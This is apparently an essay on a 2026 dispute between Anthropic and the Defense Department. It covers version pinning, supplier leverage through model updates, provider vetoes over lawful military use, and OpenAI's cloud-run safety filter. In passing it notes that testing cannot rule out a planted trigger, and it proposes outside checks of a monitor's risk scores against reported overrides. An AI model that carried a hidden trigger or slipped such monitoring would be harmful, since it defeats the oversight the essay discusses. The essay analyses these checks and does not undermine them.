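Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door and no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The same point had come up at the May hearing, where the court heard that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

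This is a serious objection to relying on version pinning, whatever one thinks of the ruling. Pinning stops the provider from changing the current version without the user's knowledge. But the user will eventually want a newer version, and can only accept or refuse what the provider chooses to offer.

The provider's influence depends on how much the user needs the upgrade. Let g be what the user would gain from the new version, compared with its best alternative and leaving aside any change it dislikes. Let c be what the disliked change would cost it. The user will sign if

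g > c

Suppose the clinic estimates that the high-dose filter would add an hour a day to its staff's work. The next version includes the filter, and its other changes would save only half an hour a day compared with the pinned version, so the clinic refuses it. Two years later, the newest version's other changes would save three hours a day, so the clinic signs, even though the filter is still included. The provider got the filter accepted without overriding the clinic, by waiting until the pinned version was far enough behind.

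The clinic can refuse again if it has a second supplier. If a rival's model would save two and a half of those three hours without the filter, g falls back to half an hour. The Department was in this position, since Hegseth could point to "many other vendors". It had much less reason than a clinic with only one supplier to fear that one company could dictate terms through its updates. Switching still took time, and the Department allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

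Hidden changes are worse than unwelcome ones because the user can't account for a change it doesn't know about. If the provider conceals a change, the user treats c in the formula as zero and signs. Pinning helps a little because it gives the user time to test a version that won't change during the test. The Department's testers tried prompts that mimicked its intended uses and compared the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Lin gave this testing considerable weight, and the government offered no evidence that it was inadequate. The testing was enough to decide the lawsuit, but it doesn't rule out a planted trigger.

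If shaping each new version makes a company a supply-chain risk, as the majority argues, then any other company that trains models is one too. Replacing Anthropic would therefore transfer that influence to another supplier. To eliminate it, the Department would have to train its own models or retrain open-weight ones itself.

### Should a supplier have a veto over a government?

The first argument against a provider veto is democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, took this position after the April decision, writing that "military authority and operational control" belong to the President and the Department, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

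There is also the practical argument that an army has to know its tools will work. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while keeping control over lawful uses. Even if two limits are tolerable, the supplier may add more later. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government in May, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. A military that has built its planning around one model can't easily replace it when the supplier adds new limits.

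Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He made a narrower case for the two limits, which rest on different grounds.

Anthropic limited Claude's use in autonomous warfare mainly because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. It is common for a manufacturer to say its product isn't fit for some purpose, and the manufacturer usually knows more than the buyer about how the product fails. But a limit of this kind should lapse once the product is good enough. The two sides could have agreed on tests Claude would have to pass for the limit to end, which would have reduced the dispute to an argument about evidence.

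The surveillance limit was partly about reliability too, since Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. But the main argument was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and a better model makes this problem worse. That is an objection to the state of the law, which is Congress's job to change, so the government's democratic argument is strongest here. "All lawful uses" also gives the public the least protection here, because the law may not yet forbid what worries people. The people under surveillance have no key, like the patients when a provider and a clinic approve a bad filter together.

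The government's best argument justifies its refusal to buy a product with limits it can't accept, but doesn't justify barring contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The government's own lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order that. Anthropic's best argument supports a limit that the company states openly in advance, leaving the customer free to go elsewhere. It would not support a hidden restriction, or a switch that let the company stop Claude during an operation, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic had or wanted either.

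A supplier's veto over a government is therefore easiest to defend when it is a right not to sell for certain purposes. Even this right is of little use if the customer can ruin the supplier for exercising it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. A company of its size could afford to refuse and go to court, but most suppliers would have accepted the government's terms.

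### Other ways to divide the control

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows all lawful purposes, but the company keeps three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would protect them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety software, and involving staff with security clearances.

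Anthropic had firm contract terms but no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI accepted looser terms but said it would keep running the software that can block a request. If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more power to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic ever had, even though such interruption was the first danger Michael cited. This suggests that the Department cared more about who claimed a right to stop the model than about who was technically able to stop it.

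In the extract OpenAI published, the clause on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department writes its own policy, so on its face it could loosen the limit by itself. OpenAI answered that the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. In early March the two sides added language against intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that is a by-product of something else.

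In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", as Lin's order records. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just announced the deal. But his criticism raises a real question about whether OpenAI may keep a filter in place when it blocks something the Department considers lawful. If it may, OpenAI in effect has a veto over the government; otherwise, its red lines depend on the Department's reading of the law.

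A contract could also let the government override a supplier's limit, provided that it records each override and publishes the number in a regular transparency report. The supplier would lose its veto, but it would know how often its limit had been overridden and could decide whether to keep selling. Congress and voters would know too. This arrangement would also remove the worst feature of the exception discussed in December, the need to phone the supplier during an operation.

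The weakness is that the government would be reporting on itself. An official who considered a surveillance programme lawful and harmless might never log it as an override, and much of the detail would be secret. Someone outside the chain of command would have to check the count. Claude Gov's monitor was already giving each prompt a risk score and storing the score where Anthropic couldn't read it. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could compare those scores with the overrides the Department reported, without giving the company any view of military operations.
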